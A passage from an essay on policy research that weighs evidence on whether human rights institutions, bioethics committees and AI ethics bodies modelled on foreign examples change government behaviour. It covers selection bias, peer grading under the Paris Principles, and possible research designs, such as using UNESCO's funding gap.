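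The safeguards also seem to matter. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram 2017) combined statistical analysis of these institutions with case studies and found that formal safeguards made them much more effective, even in authoritarian states and states in transition. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support. Someone who recovered a pension with an ombudsman's help, for example, has a reason to object if the government tries to close the office. The Paris Principles treat this power as optional, so a state could copy the model faithfully without including it.

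Together, these two findings suggest that a late copy can work if it copies the right features. But governments also choose which safeguards to adopt, which introduces selection bias again. A government willing to be criticised may both give its ombudsman secure funding and follow the ombudsman's advice, in which case that willingness explains both. The same pattern appears in authoritarian states, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some authoritarian governments tolerate criticism more than others.

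Peru, one of their cases, is harder to explain this way. Its 1993 constitution created an ombudsman a year after President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support, so the government was not eager to have its power checked. The office nevertheless investigated complaints that state clinics had sterilised women without proper consent, and criticised the conduct of the 2000 election.

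States had an outside incentive to adopt strong safeguards. A committee of human rights institutions from different countries grades its peers against the Paris Principles, and those with an "A" may speak at the UN Human Rights Council. The committee has downgraded institutions in Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela, among others. A government that wants this standing for its institution has to give it at least some independence on paper, much as Singapore had to satisfy foreign drug regulators. But the grading has limits. Qatar's institution kept its "A" although Alkarama, a human rights group, said it was not independent of the government.

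### How far this applies to ethics committees

Most ethics committees lack the power to handle individual complaints, which Linos and Pegram found particularly useful. A patient who thinks a hospital enrolled her in a trial without her consent can't usually take the case to the national ethics committee, and the committee couldn't demand the hospital's records if she did. Few people therefore have reason to be grateful to the committee. Committees that review research plans are partly an exception, but the hospitals and companies that use them do so more because they need approval than because they support the committees. President Obama's commission did investigate the Guatemala experiments, but at his request.

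Another of Cole and Ramirez's results may carry over better to AI. Ramirez suggests that human rights institutions reduced torture but did not improve free speech because nearly every country agrees that torture is wrong, while many do not see restrictions on speech as a serious problem. American bioethics commissions likewise had more success with the definition of death than with embryos. By this reasoning, an AI ethics body would have more influence over software that helps people make biological weapons than over police use of facial recognition, which many governments want.

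If the same five-year delay applied to the first two AI safety institutes, founded at the end of 2023, any wider effect would not appear until the end of 2028. The delay need not be the same, since an institute can find a software flaw in days. But five years is probably not too long to wait for councils that hope to change how ministries behave, and Canada's first council and Singapore's have already had that long.

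By late 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable study relating how a large number of bioethics or AI bodies were founded to what they later changed. In the WHO survey, committees reported on their own staff and output, and other researchers have counted opinions, AI strategies and binding rules. None of this work tests whether a body's origin affects its results.

The main obstacle is that nobody keeps a record of unethical research or of harm from government algorithms comparable to the yearly repression scores, which are imperfect but cover most countries over decades and do not come from the institutions under study. A country that starts keeping such a record will seem to get worse, as Indonesia or Argentina might after founding a commission. It would be easier to count decisions, such as research plans that a committee sent back or bills that ministers amended after its advice.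 But a researcher would still have to read the earlier drafts to find out what the committee had changed, and would need similar records from countries without a committee.

Repeating Tolbert and Zucker's study with AI strategies would be much easier. A researcher could test whether the size of a country's AI industry predicted adoption better in 2018 than in 2024. That would help show whether motives had changed, but not what the strategies achieved.

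UNESCO's bioethics programme may offer a way to reduce selection bias. UNESCO lost American funding in 2012 and 2013 after it admitted Palestine, which was unrelated to medical ethics in the countries waiting for help. If some governments had asked for a committee and had to wait only because the money ran out, a researcher could compare them with those that UNESCO had already helped. Both groups would have wanted a committee, so a later difference would be better evidence of the committees' effect. The comparison would require UNESCO to release its records of who asked and when, and the programme helped found so few committees that even a large effect might be hard to detect.
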